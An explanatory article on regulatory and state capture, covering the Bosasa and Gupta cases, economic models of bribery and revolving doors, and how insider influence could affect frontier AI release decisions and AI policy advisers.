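# How regulatory capture by insiders is detected and prevented in the oversight of powerful firms

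## What regulatory capture and state capture mean

Regulatory capture is the steering of a public authority's decisions away from the public interest and toward the interests of the firms it oversees. The term comes from the study of American regulatory commissions, and writers now apply it to financial supervisors, drug agencies and safety inspectorates in many countries. State capture is a newer term for a private network's control of appointments, contracts or rules across several public bodies at once. Both usually depend on people inside a public body or close to it, and a case from South Africa's prisons illustrates how much one such person can do.

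In 2004 South Africa's Department of Correctional Services invited private firms for the first time to bid to run its prison kitchens, advertising the tender on 21 May. The Mail & Guardian's *Prisons graft* (2009) published leaked emails from Bosasa, a facilities company, showing that its co-founder Danny Mansell had sent more than 90% of the bid conditions and specifications to a colleague, Angelo Agrizzi, on 1 May. Rival caterers received the same text, with the same spelling mistakes, three weeks later. On 6 August the department gave Bosasa the entire contract, worth R239 million a year for three years.

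There is evidence that Bosasa supplied text for tenders as well as receiving an early copy. In October 2005 Agrizzi emailed six pages of equipment specifications to Patrick Gillingham, the department's chief financial officer. Four days later the same pages appeared in a public tender for prison televisions, which a company part-owned by Bosasa won. Agrizzi testified that his report on prison catering became the "blueprint" for the kitchen specifications, according to IOL's *Bosasa manipulated tender specifications to suit bids, inquiry hears*. The Special Investigating Unit, a state anti-corruption body, concluded that Gillingham had let the company determine the specifications of tenders for which it would bid, according to *Zondo Commission* (2019) by the campaign group Corruption Watch. A judicial commission under Raymond Zondo later accepted that Gillingham had helped Bosasa develop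 the kitchen specifications and tailor them to its own advantage, in a passage quoted in Corruption Watch's *Zondo final report* (2022).

A contractor on a later Bosasa project told the Mail & Guardian's reporters that seeing a tender early was no advantage because the specifications were standard, but an industry source said the advantage was knowing the quantities weeks before anyone else. A firm that writes the specification has a further advantage, since it can choose requirements that it meets and its rivals do not. Agrizzi said that Bosasa paid for this influence with monthly cash to Gillingham and to Linda Mti, the head of the department. Both men refused to testify before the commission for fear of incriminating themselves, and in March 2022 both were on trial for fraud and corruption. The Citizen's *Taxpayers paid for Bosasa bribes* reported that the company's bribes across its government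 contracts came to more than R75 million, and that it built them into its prices, so taxpayers bore the cost. Zondo compared Bosasa to a player who had made sure "that the referee was theirs", The Citizen also reported.

### The terms

Strictly speaking, the Bosasa case is one of corrupt procurement, because the department was buying meals from the firm rather than regulating it. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules for firms, such as by licensing them, inspecting them, fining them or forbidding what they propose to do. The case is relevant here because firms can use almost the same method on a regulator, drafting the standard by which an official will judge them so that they have much less to fear from the judgement.

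The public interest is harder to define. A working definition is the outcome that leaves everyone a decision affects best off on the whole, counting the firms' costs and profits alongside everyone else's gains and losses. The law that sets up a regulator usually names some part of this, such as safe aircraft or effective medicines, and leaves the rest to judgement, on which people differ. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese observes that the political left sees capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while the right sees it in strict laws that burden small businesses and new competitors.

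Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, consistently directs its regulator's decisions toward the industry's interest and away from the public's. This definition follows the one that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss gave in their edited collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach notes that the editors themselves doubt whether any case meets this demanding definition without controversy. Their nearest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, which controlled fares and routes for American airlines, but they think the evidence for capture there is weaker than its reputation suggests.

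State capture means that a private network has enough control over appointments, contracts or rules at several public bodies to serve its own ends. Bosasa also had contracts with the post office, the airports company and the departments of home affairs, justice and transport, but having contracts with several bodies does not by itself amount to controlling them. The Zondo Commission, which used its own definition of state capture, took the Gupta family's business network as its central example. According to the commission's *Part VI Vol. 3*, the network targeted government departments and state-owned enterprises from at least 2011, and these bodies then paid billions of rand to companies that the Guptas controlled or that paid them kickbacks.

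### Where the ideas come from

Americans worried about business influence over government long before anyone called it capture. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed a theory that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. Public anger at an industry leads the government to create a commission, which is zealous at first. Then the public loses interest while the industry stays interested, and the commission gradually comes to protect the firms it once pursued, even if nobody involved is corrupt.

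The economist George Stigler proposed a harsher theory in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which treated regulation as a good with a market. An industry wants things that only the state can provide, above all the exclusion of new competitors, and it can offer politicians votes and money in return. Consumers lose, but each loses so little that few find it worthwhile to organise against the deal, whereas a handful of firms with a great deal at stake will organise for it. On this view, firms seek regulation from the start, so capture does not depend on an agency growing old. Wallach credits the capture theories of that period with helping to bring about the deregulation of American air travel, trucking and long-distance telephone calls, and counts them among the most politically influential work in social science.

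Stigler could more or less take the state and its laws for granted, but Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann were studying countries that had recently left communism and were still writing the basic rules of a market economy. Their World Bank paper "Seize the State, Seize the Day" (2000), based on a survey of firms in 22 such countries, defines "state capture" as private payments to officials that shape laws and decrees, and "administrative corruption" as payments that distort how existing rules are applied. Bosasa's bribes were administrative corruption under these definitions, since they bought contracts and not laws. The use of "state capture" has since widened, largely because of South Africa, and the definition above includes appointments and contracts as well as rules.

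### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture comes in degrees, and the most important distinction for policy is whether a regulation is still worth having despite it. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter define this distinction using the regulation's benefits B, its costs K, and the loss C that capture causes. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some threshold η, which is zero if any net gain is enough. Capture is strong if it pushes the regulation below the threshold, so that B − K − C < η, and weak if the regulation still meets the threshold.

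Suppose a food-safety rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and capture counts as strong when the net benefit falls below zero. If the industry's influence destroys 30 of the benefits, a net benefit of 10 remains and the capture is weak. If it destroys 50, the capture is strong, because the public would be better off with no rule. Strong capture doesn't always take more influence than weak capture, because a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 95 would be strongly captured after losing only 10 of its benefits. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. This matters to them because only strong capture would justify abolishing the regulation, and abolition was the favourite remedy for decades.

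The word "weak" is somewhat misleading, however, because the comparison is with having no rule, not with the rule the public should have had. A safety regime with benefits of 1,000 and costs of 60 could lose 900 of those benefits to industry influence and still count as weakly captured, because the remaining 100 exceeds the costs.

Industries also want different things from their influence. In Stigler's account, firms wanted rules that keep competitors out. Wallach suspects that the tobacco company Philip Morris did too when it lobbied in the 2000s for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, since a large incumbent can bear heavy regulation more easily than an upstart can. In corrosive capture, firms instead use their influence to weaken or remove rules. Moss and Carpenter think this is now probably the more common kind, because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and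 the environment, where firms mostly want less of it. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accepts that description but concludes that if firms now merely resist regulation rather than using it against competitors, the word "capture" has lost its meaning and should perhaps be retired. That conclusion seems hasty, because firms that quietly disable their inspectorate have taken control of it in the sense that matters to the public, even if the early theorists had something else in mind.

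The remedy depends on the kind of capture. Abolishing a rule that shelters incumbents lets competitors in, but abolishing one that the industry has already weakened finishes the deregulation the industry wanted. For strong corrosive capture, Moss and Carpenter therefore recommend that the state replace the failed regulator with a better one.

### What looks like capture and is not

Every regulatory decision favours somebody, so the fact that someone gained from it does not prove that they arranged it. Wallach observes that people are strongly tempted to infer capture anyway, because the accusation spares them from explaining what is wrong with an agency's policy and lets them dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of the industry.

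An agency whose officials take bribes is not necessarily captured. Officials of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, took bribes and lavish gifts from the companies they regulated, and many commentators considered the agency a textbook case of capture. Christopher Carrigan examined its history for Moss and Carpenter's volume and found that its preference for more drilling had broad public support and came in large part from voters and elected legislators, so the bribes did not necessarily set the policy. The oil industry may, however, have helped shape public opinion. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that enforcement of American mine-safety rules also shifts with the political leadership in Washington and with public attention after accidents, beyond any effect of what the industry does.

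Incompetence and underfunding produce the same symptoms as capture. Coglianese also mentions laziness and shortsightedness. Any of these can benefit an industry at the public's expense without the industry having done anything. An inspectorate with forty inspectors for four thousand sites will miss violations even if the industry has never contacted it. But if the industry lobbied the legislature to keep the number at forty, the underfunding is a means of corrosive capture.

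A regulator may also side with an industry because it honestly agrees with it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the record and found that the decision had the support of engineers, who feared interference, manufacturers, who feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and listeners' groups. Broadcasters were divided, and some of the strongest support for expansion came from among them, although later writers took the decision as a classic case of incumbents shutting out competitors. Nolan McCarty has shown with a formal model that in very complex fields a regulator who sincerely pursues the public interest may still end up favouring the industry, because the industry has the information. That result may even be the best available if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

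Of these, honest agreement is the hardest to distinguish from capture, because regulators can also be influenced through shared outlook, status and relationships, without payment or promise. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. A regulator influenced in this way also sincerely believes that what suits the industry suits the public. Kwak concedes that cultural capture may not satisfy Carpenter and Moss's definition, which emphasizes what the industry intends and does. It can satisfy the definition used here if firms cultivate the outlook and the relationships, since that is an action by the firms even if nobody breaks a rule.

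### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone who has a say in a public decision, or privileged access to it, and also has a tie to the firm concerned. The tie may be financial, as with Gillingham, or it may be family, friendship, a past job or the hope of a future one. Having such a tie is not misconduct in itself. Many insiders hold their positions because they know the industry, and a regulator with no such people on its staff would be easy to fool.

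A minister is an insider if a relative profits from a company that depends on the ministry. A president can have the same kind of tie. Jacob Zuma, as South Africa's president, appointed the ministers in charge of state enterprises. By the Zondo Commission's count, his son had acquired a dozen company directorships by 2010, at least eleven of them in Gupta-owned firms. A board appointee is an insider if, for example, she votes on a state railway's order for locomotives while her business partner is among the bidders. An inspector of oil platforms is an insider if he hopes for a job with the operator of the platform he is inspecting.

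Other insiders do not work for the state. The US Federal Aviation Administration authorises engineers employed by the aircraft maker Boeing to check, on the agency's behalf, that parts of a new design meet the rules. This arrangement, known as delegated certification, gives a public power to people paid by the firm they check. Outside auditors are in a comparable position, because investors and regulators rely on their verdict and the firm under audit pays for it. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for the audit.

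### Frontier AI models

Insiders may come to influence decisions about releasing a frontier model, an AI model among the most capable of its time. A small number of companies train such models on very large clusters of computers to write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks. A release decision covers whether, when and with what safeguards a model becomes available outside the company that developed it. It concerns the public because many of the people a bad decision could harm have no part in the transaction. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help an engineer repair them, but it can also help a thief steal records from a hospital that was never the developer's customer. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies. The developer stands to gain revenue and a lead over its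 rivals by releasing early. It also knows far more about the model than any official does, so an official who wants to judge the risk will usually have to start by asking the developer.

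## Why officials come to favour the firms they oversee

An official who learns from a developer that its new model is dangerous can report the danger or keep quiet. The simplest explanation for silence is that the firm has offered the official something in return, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when to expect such deals. But officials also favour firms without any deal, because they share the firm's outlook, depend on it for information, or hope to work in its industry one day. A rule that stops deals may not change what an official believes, so the remedy depends on why the official favours the firm.

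### A bargain to hide evidence

In 1986 the French economist Jean Tirole published a model of an organisation with three parties: a principal who sets the terms, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; journal version 1991) applied the model to regulation, with Congress as the principal, a monopoly as the agent, and a regulatory agency as the supervisor.

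The monopoly knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress, which pays it, does not. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one collects more than it needs, and economists call the excess an information rent. The agency has the time and expertise to investigate, and sometimes it finds proof that costs are low. It cannot forge such proof, but it can hide it by telling Congress that it found nothing. Congress cannot tell whether that report is true, so the firm keeps its rent as long as the agency stays silent.

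A firm that gains R if the evidence stays hidden would spend up to R to hide it. But favours to officials are an inefficient way to transfer value, because the firm has to disguise them and the official might prefer cash to the hospitality on offer. If each dollar of benefit to the official costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, the most the official can receive is R/(1 + λ). The government can compete by paying the official a reward s for producing the evidence. According to Mark Armstrong and David Sappington, buying the official's silence is too expensive for the firm when (1 + λ)s is at least as large as R.

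Laffont and Tirole treat the risk of legal sanctions as part of λ. Separating it out makes the choices easier to see. If investigators catch an official who hides evidence with probability p, and that official then loses F, the condition becomes

s + pF ≥ R/(1 + λ)

where λ now covers only the other costs of delivering a favour.

Firms can win officials' favour with money or other benefits. The Nobel Prize (2014) committee's background paper on Tirole's work uses "bribe" as shorthand for any compensation, including a lucrative job. Laffont and Tirole consider cash bribes feasible but uncommon. They think officials more often favour a firm because they hope to work for it or its lawyers, or because they have friends in the industry. A firm can also win favour by not criticising the agency in public, or by giving campaign money to politicians who have influence over the agency.

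### A worked example

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by releasing a model a few months early, and an official holds test results that would delay the release if reported. The developer has to spend two dollars to give the official one dollar of benefit (λ = 1). The official gets no reward for reporting (s = 0). Investigators catch one in ten officials who hide such results (p = 0.1), and those they catch lose $5 million (F) in fines, earnings and reputation.

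The developer can then offer the official up to $50 million in value, while the official's expected penalty is $0.5 million. A purely selfish official would accept anything above $0.5 million, so the developer can offer far less than the maximum. A job paying $200,000 a year more than the government does would provide enough in under three years.

The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

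| Change | Most the developer can offer | Reward plus expected penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $0.5m | No |
| Detection becomes certain (p = 1) | $50m | $5m | No |
| Official's penalty rises tenfold (F = $50m) | $50m | $5m | No |
| Each dollar of favour costs the firm $4 (λ = 3) | $25m | $0.5m | No |
| Official earns $49.5m for reporting | $50m | $50m | Just |
| Developer pays a $990m fine if caught | $0.5m | $0.5m | Just |
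| Early release is worth only $1m (R = $1m) | $0.5m | $0.5m | Just |

Even certain detection would not deter the bargain, because the penalty is only a tenth of what the developer can offer. Raising the penalty alone would work only if it reached $500 million, and hardly anyone has that much to lose. Making favours harder to provide would work only if each dollar of benefit cost the developer $200. Each measure can close a smaller gap or help close a large one, but none can realistically deter the bargain here on its own.

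In theory, a reward of $49.5 million would be enough to get an official to report a danger. The Nobel committee objects to the cost to taxpayers, who would have to pay the reward even to honest officials who would have reported without it. Large rewards would also tempt officials to report dangers that do not exist. Laffont and Tirole avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can forge the evidence.

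Fining the developer works better than fining the official because the developer can pay. If the bargain is worth $100 million and investigators catch one case in ten, a $990 million fine has an expected cost of $99 million, which leaves only $1 million to gain. If they caught one case in a hundred, the fine would have to be almost $10 billion to have the same effect.

Giving the evidence to more people also helps. Suppose ten officials hold the test results and the government promises $5 million to whichever of them reports first. Each official would then need at least $5.5 million to stay silent. This would cost the developer $11 million per official, or $110 million in total, which is more than the early release is worth. With nine officials, the total would be $99 million, slightly less than the release is worth. The government would risk paying a reward of $5 million rather than $49.5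 million.

Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to reduce R, the amount a low-cost firm gains by appearing inefficient. In their model, Congress does this by reimbursing more of the costs of a firm that appears inefficient. A low-cost firm then has less reason to buy the agency's silence. The drawback is a weaker incentive to cut costs. Tirole's *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993) extends the argument to bureaucratic rules in general. For example, governments often award contracts mainly on price because an officer free to judge quality could favour a friend.

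A release rule could work in the same way. If every frontier model had to wait 90 days after its developer submitted it for testing, whatever the tests found, no official could sell a developer an earlier date. But officials also could not extend the wait for a model that tests showed needed a year of repairs. A firm will pay for influence only over decisions that depend on what the official reports, and those are also the decisions in which the official's expertise is useful.

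In Laffont and Tirole's model, the government foresees that the firm might bribe the agency and sets its terms so that a bribe would not be worthwhile, and nobody offers or takes one. Society still loses through weaker incentives and higher prices. The firm can also be worse off than if bribery were impossible, since the government cuts its rent in response to the threat. Anyone looking for capture may therefore find no bribery in an agency that has become rigid because the government feared bribery.

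They also find that a group's influence depends on whether it gains from the government's ignorance. An environmental group that wants less of a polluting product might want the agency to hide evidence that a plant is efficient, whereas consumers who want more of the product have no reason to hide it. By the same logic, a developer with reassuring test results wants officials to publish them and has a reason to buy their silence only when the results are bad.

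### Favour without a bargain

All of this assumes that officials care only about their own gain. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012), the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro cites considerable evidence that officials also want to serve the public, and argues that industries can capture them anyway.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), James Kwak examines the cultural capture of American financial regulators before the crash of 2008. He argues that the financial sector won regulators over partly "by convincing them that financial deregulation was in the public interest" (quoted in ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center). He suggests this happens because regulators are more receptive to people they regard as members of their own group, to people of higher social, economic or intellectual status, and to people in their social networks.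 A bank supervisor who trained as an economist may give a bank's economist an easier hearing than a tenants' organiser with an equally good argument. The effects add up if the bank's economist is also rich, admired and a former classmate.

None of the terms in the inequality above has much effect on this supervisor. Investigators have no secret payment to find, and a reward for reporting evidence does not help if the supervisor sincerely thinks the evidence is unimportant. Reducing contact with the firm may help, and some bank supervisors rotate their examiners for this reason, but friendships and professional training also influence supervisors from outside the office.

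Officials are entitled to their own opinions, which makes cultural capture hard to identify. In the blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) says that the hard part of writing the chapter was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology. An official who favours light regulation on ideological grounds should hold that view whoever argues for it, whereas a culturally captured official is influenced by who is arguing. In practice, people with similar views become friends, so an observer who finds both friendship and agreement cannot easily tell which came first.

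Dependence on the firm for information can have a similar effect on officials who have no friends in the industry. Nolan McCarty models this mechanism for complex fields in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. As a simplified example, suppose a new product needs between zero and twelve months of safety testing, with every length equally likely. An official who knows nothing else does best to require six months, and will be wrong by three months on average. The developer knows the right length but always asks for two months less. The official does better by accepting the developer's figure, so an official who is sincerely trying to get the length right errs by two months in the developer's favour every time.

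A developer that expected the official to add two months to its proposal would cut the proposal by another two months. The official needs an independent source of knowledge, which need not be as good as the developer's. Government testers who could estimate the right length to within a month, on average, would know less than the developer but still give the official better advice, because their errors would not all be in the same direction.

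According to Shapiro, agencies routinely depend on regulated firms for most of their information, which makes them more likely to adopt the policies those firms prefer. Even if every submission is accurate and an official reads them all conscientiously, the official still hears far more about what a rule would cost than about the injuries it would prevent.

### Evidence from people who changed jobs

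The hope of a future job can influence an official even without a deal. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former American assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who was too strict with defence contractors might be "damaging his opportunity for a second career". An officer can see this without a contractor saying anything. The economists De Chiara and Schwarz model jobs and bribes as different tools for the same purpose. For the firm, a job has the advantage that other officials can see it. Hiring lenient regulators shows those still in office that the firm rewards leniency, which a secret payment cannot do.

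Three American studies have tried to measure the reasons for these moves. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, studied lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress. It compared each lobbyist's disclosed lobbying revenue before and after the former employer left office. When a senator left, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked in that senator's office fell by 24%. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

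The study is good evidence that clients pay for connections as well as expertise, because a lobbyist does not become less skilled when a senator retires. It does not establish that the clients got the laws they wanted, since they may have been paying for a meeting or for a better guess at what the senator would do. The study also looked at legislators, who face voters, so its findings may not apply to regulators, most of whom are not elected.

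In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, some of whom later joined law firms that file patent applications. Those who did had granted over 10% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

The evidence suggests that patent examiners favoured firms that later hired them to keep their job options open, more than because those firms had unusually good applications. The examiners were also lenient toward other prospective employers, especially in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents were of lower quality, measured by how often later patents cited them. The study does not show that any firm promised an examiner a job, but the hope of being hired would have been enough to encourage leniency.

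However, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) reports that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American securities law, had generally been tougher than their colleagues if they went on to private law firms, although there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. In the study, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal traced the careers of 336 of the commission's lawyers, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected as a share of investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the case named the chief executive.

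A theory in Tirole's 1993 paper would explain why officials come to favour the firms they oversee. Officials rarely earn bonuses, so much of their motivation comes from the chance to show future employers their ability. That can make them work hard, provided that outsiders can see their performance and judge their ability from it. Tirole suggests that lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission stress the legal side of a case to impress law firms, while the agency's economists want to impress other economists.

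This helps explain the difference between patent examiners and SEC lawyers. A lawyer who beats a large company in court has publicly shown a skill that other large companies will pay for. An examiner who correctly refuses an application does so in one file among hundreds, and the applicant's lawyers are the people most likely to notice. The revolving door should therefore be least harmful where toughness is visible and takes skill. However, the SEC evidence is limited because the sample included only cases that the commission had decided to bring. Lawyers could be tough in court and still help a future employer's client by never opening an investigation, which a study of filed cases would miss.

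### Rules on jobs, shares and pay

A cooling-off period stops a former official from working for a regulated firm, or lobbying for it, for a fixed time. US federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for one year after leaving, and permanently bars all former officials from representing a private party in a specific matter they handled personally and substantially.

A short ban on joining a firm does little to deter an official from trading favours for a job there. Suppose the job pays $500,000 a year more than the government does, for ten years. Delaying it by a year reduces the benefit from $5 million to $4.5 million, still nine times the expected penalty in the example above. The ban does more to reduce the value of the official's connections and inside knowledge. After two years, some of the official's contacts will have left their posts and some of the knowledge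 will be out of date.

In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied federal post-employment restrictions that apply only above a certain salary. They found that salaries bunched just below the threshold. At the agencies with the most regulatory power and the closest dealings with high-paying industries, about a third of regulators appeared to be holding their pay down to avoid the restrictions, giving up around 5% of their potential earnings. This is evidence that regulators value their job prospects after leaving government, and that a restriction with a salary threshold will miss some of the people it is meant for.

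The main argument against long bans is that they keep people who know the industry out of government. Laffont and Tirole make this point about managers, for whom the market is tight. A 30-year-old engineer may never join the government if she would have to give up the only trade she knows for two years after leaving. A ban would also weaken the incentive to impress private employers, which seems to have made the SEC's lawyers tough. A ban on lobbying one's former colleagues is easier to justify than a ban on working in the industry, because it stops the sale of access and lets people go on using their skills.

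Bans on holding shares bring much more benefit for the burden they impose. An official who owns a fraction a of a firm gains aR when the firm gains R, even if the firm offers the official nothing. In the example, an official with a 0.5% stake would gain $0.5 million by hiding the test results, as much as the expected penalty. Selling the stake removes that incentive, and the official keeps their knowledge. The burden falls mainly on people who hold shares in private companies, which can be hard to sell, or who would owe a large tax bill. American law eases the tax problem by letting officials who must sell postpone the tax. The bans do not cover shares held by friends or shares that a future employer might grant.

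Recusal means an official with a tie to a firm stays out of decisions about it. This works well if the tie is to one firm among many and a competent colleague can take over. It works badly at the top of an agency, because subordinates usually know what their boss would have wanted. It also works badly in an industry with only a few firms, where it can remove the people who understand the most important cases.

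Higher pay gives officials more to lose. Raising the salary of an official with 20 years left to serve by $200,000 a year adds $4 million to F, which in the example raises the expected penalty from $0.5 million to $0.9 million. This hardly matters against a possible offer of $50 million, but few officials ever face such an offer, and higher pay makes ordinary offers less tempting. Higher pay also gives the agency a wider choice of recruits. This may be the stronger reason to raise pay, because an agency with its own experts depends less on the firm's.

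The Nobel committee's paper describes a problem with all these rules. Selfish officials need tight control and public-spirited ones do best with wide discretion, but the government often cannot tell which kind it has hired. Rules strict enough for selfish officials may drive away public-spirited ones, who would have accepted lower pay but dislike being treated as suspects.

### Staff moves in AI

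Governments that want to test frontier models have to compete for staff with the companies that build them. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests such models for the government, has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, while the leading American developers commonly advertise well over $300,000, not counting shares. According to a 2026 column in the Indian business newspaper Mint, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, including recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join.

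Taking a pay cut to become an evaluator is some evidence of public spirit, because people who care mainly about money would have stayed where they were. It is weaker evidence about what they will do later, since they can still leave for a better-paid job. An evaluator on a two-year contract may reasonably wonder which companies will be hiring when it ends. Whether that makes the evaluator lenient or strict should depend on what the companies can see of the work. Finding a flaw that a developer's own engineers missed shows skill, so testing may resemble the SEC's court cases more than patent examination. Advising a delay to a release shows less skill and costs the future employer money, so evaluators may be more lenient there.

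Shared outlook is harder to assess. Evaluators who used to work at a laboratory will tend to share its assumptions about which risks are serious and how much testing is normal, and they may have friends there. The column reports that many of the institute's staff privately want more government intervention, which would be surprising if they had simply adopted the industry's views. But the heads of the companies also say they want regulation, so the staff's position does little to show that they are independent.

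People have also moved from government to AI firms. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October and said the fees would go to charity. The committee that then vetted the jobs of former British ministers advised him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after leaving office. That condition addresses access, but not any effect that the prospect of such posts might have on ministers still in office. There is no evidence that this prospect influenced Sunak.

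The institute could sensibly start by requiring evaluators to sell any shares in AI developers and keeping them off their former employer's models for a year or two. Recusal loses a lot of expertise here, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and a former employee may be the person who best understands how one of them works. The institute could reduce the loss by letting such people explain the company's methods to colleagues while leaving the judgement to others. Assigning them to a competitor's model would avoid leniency toward former colleagues, but they might be somewhat hostile to a company they used to compete with.

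### The Sacks waivers

The United States faced a more serious version of the problem in 2025, when David Sacks, co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He served as a special government employee, a part-time status that let him keep his position at Craft.

Federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests. Whoever appointed an official can waive the ban after deciding that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the official's work. In March 2025 David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed such a waiver for the cryptocurrency work of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to the waiver, Sacks and his venture capital firm, Craft, had sold more than $200 million of digital-asset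 investments, including $85 million attributable to Sacks personally. A second waiver let Sacks work on AI policy while keeping some AI interests.

In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through funds, including 449 in companies with ties to AI. It also reported that his public filings did not give the full value of his remaining investments. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said the newspaper had moved on to a new accusation each time his side disproved one. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules for special government employees and that the job had cost him money.

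That defence has some merit. The waiver records that Sacks sold large holdings in industries the administration was about to help, which was a real financial cost. The newspaper's count includes companies that only use or sell AI software, few of which would gain from any one decision about frontier models. An adviser with no experience of the industry would also have had to rely more on what companies told the White House.

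The remaining interest could be significant, because an adviser on national policy affects a whole sector. If an official holds $10 million of AI investments and a policy raises their value by 5%, the official gains $500,000, whether the money is in one company or four hundred. Federal ethics rules let whoever grants a waiver consider how large an interest is relative to the person's total wealth, which makes the standard more lenient for the rich. For someone with a billion dollars, a $10 million interest is only 1% of their wealth. Recusal would not have solved the problem, because Sacks could not have done his job while staying out of every decision that affected AI companies. The realistic alternatives were to sell more or to appoint somebody else.

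The decision to grant the waivers also rested with the White House, which wanted Sacks in the post. An independent ethics body with the power to refuse would have had less reason to grant them. This does not prove that Sacks's investments changed his advice. He had favoured light regulation before he took office, and someone with the same opinions and no shares might have recommended the same policies. But a waiver removes the legal risk of acting on a financial interest, and it leaves the public to judge the adviser's motives without knowing how much money is involved.

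Sacks left the post in 2026 to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with Sacks to influence AI policy in Congress, was continuing that work inside the White House.

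## How South Africa's commission established that the state had been captured

South Africa has investigated capture more thoroughly than almost any other country. From 2018 to 2022 the Zondo Commission, led by the then deputy chief justice, examined whether the Gupta family had gained control of parts of the state while Jacob Zuma was president. Three brothers from India, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh (also known as Tony), led the family, whose businesses included computers, mining and a newspaper. Like a criminal court, the commission had to decide who had done what, but it also had to decide whether hundreds of separate acts were part of one project.

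### A president who could not choose his judge

The inquiry began with complaints to Thuli Madonsela, the Public Protector, an ombudsman with constitutional power to investigate misconduct in government. According to her report, *State of Capture* (2016), the first complainant relied only on media reports and asked whether the Guptas had offered cabinet posts to Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, and Vytjie Mentor, a former member of parliament. Another allegation was that the family had known beforehand that Des van Rooyen would become finance minister.

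Madonsela finished her report in October 2016, as her term ended, without the time or money for a full investigation. She therefore directed Zuma to appoint a judicial commission and to let the chief justice choose its head. Zuma went to court, arguing that the constitution gave the power to appoint commissions to the president alone. In December 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that Madonsela's direction was binding and that Zuma had a conflict of interest that barred him from choosing the judge, because his own conduct and his son's business interests were at issue. The chief justice chose Zondo, and Zuma made the appointment in January 2018, a few weeks before he resigned.

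Zuma still wrote the terms of reference, according to GI ACE, a research programme on corruption. They went much further than Madonsela had envisaged. According to PARI's *The Zondo Commission* (2022), a summary by a South African research institute, they covered corruption in contracts awarded by state entities and government departments generally. A very broad mandate can hobble an inquiry, as a narrow one can, because it spreads investigators too thinly. Madonsela had wanted a report within 180 days, but the commission took more than four years. Even then it heard only two witnesses on Alexkor, the state diamond company. It received about 8,000 pages of statements and applications from people implicated in that evidence, and Zondo wrote that he had investigated the company only as far as time allowed.

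The commission could search premises, compel people to testify and demand documents. Terence Nombembe, a former auditor-general, led its investigators, and the advocate Paul Pretorius led its legal team. According to the South African government's *State Capture Commission of Inquiry frequently asked questions*, the commission sat for more than 400 days, issued 3,171 summonses and assembled about 1.7 million pages of documentary evidence. The government gives the number of witnesses as 278 in one place and over 300 in another. The evidence implicated some 1,438 people. All the hearings were televised, and the inquiry cost almost R1 billion.

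According to the Zondo Commission's *Part IV Vol. 1*, the technology firm EOH was the only company to approach the commission and ask to disclose its own wrongdoing. Its new chief executive, Stephen van Coller, had hired forensic investigators instead of denying the press reports about the firm.

### What the commission meant by state capture

Neither South African law nor the terms of reference defined state capture, so the commission had to define it. It described state capture as a project in which a fairly small group, with a network of collaborators inside and outside the state, "conspired systematically" to redirect public resources to itself. The group did this mainly by placing and removing people at public bodies and by reorganising procurement. It also weakened law enforcement and the intelligence services, undermined oversight and manipulated what the public heard. The commission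 thought the group aimed to secure future political power as well as money.

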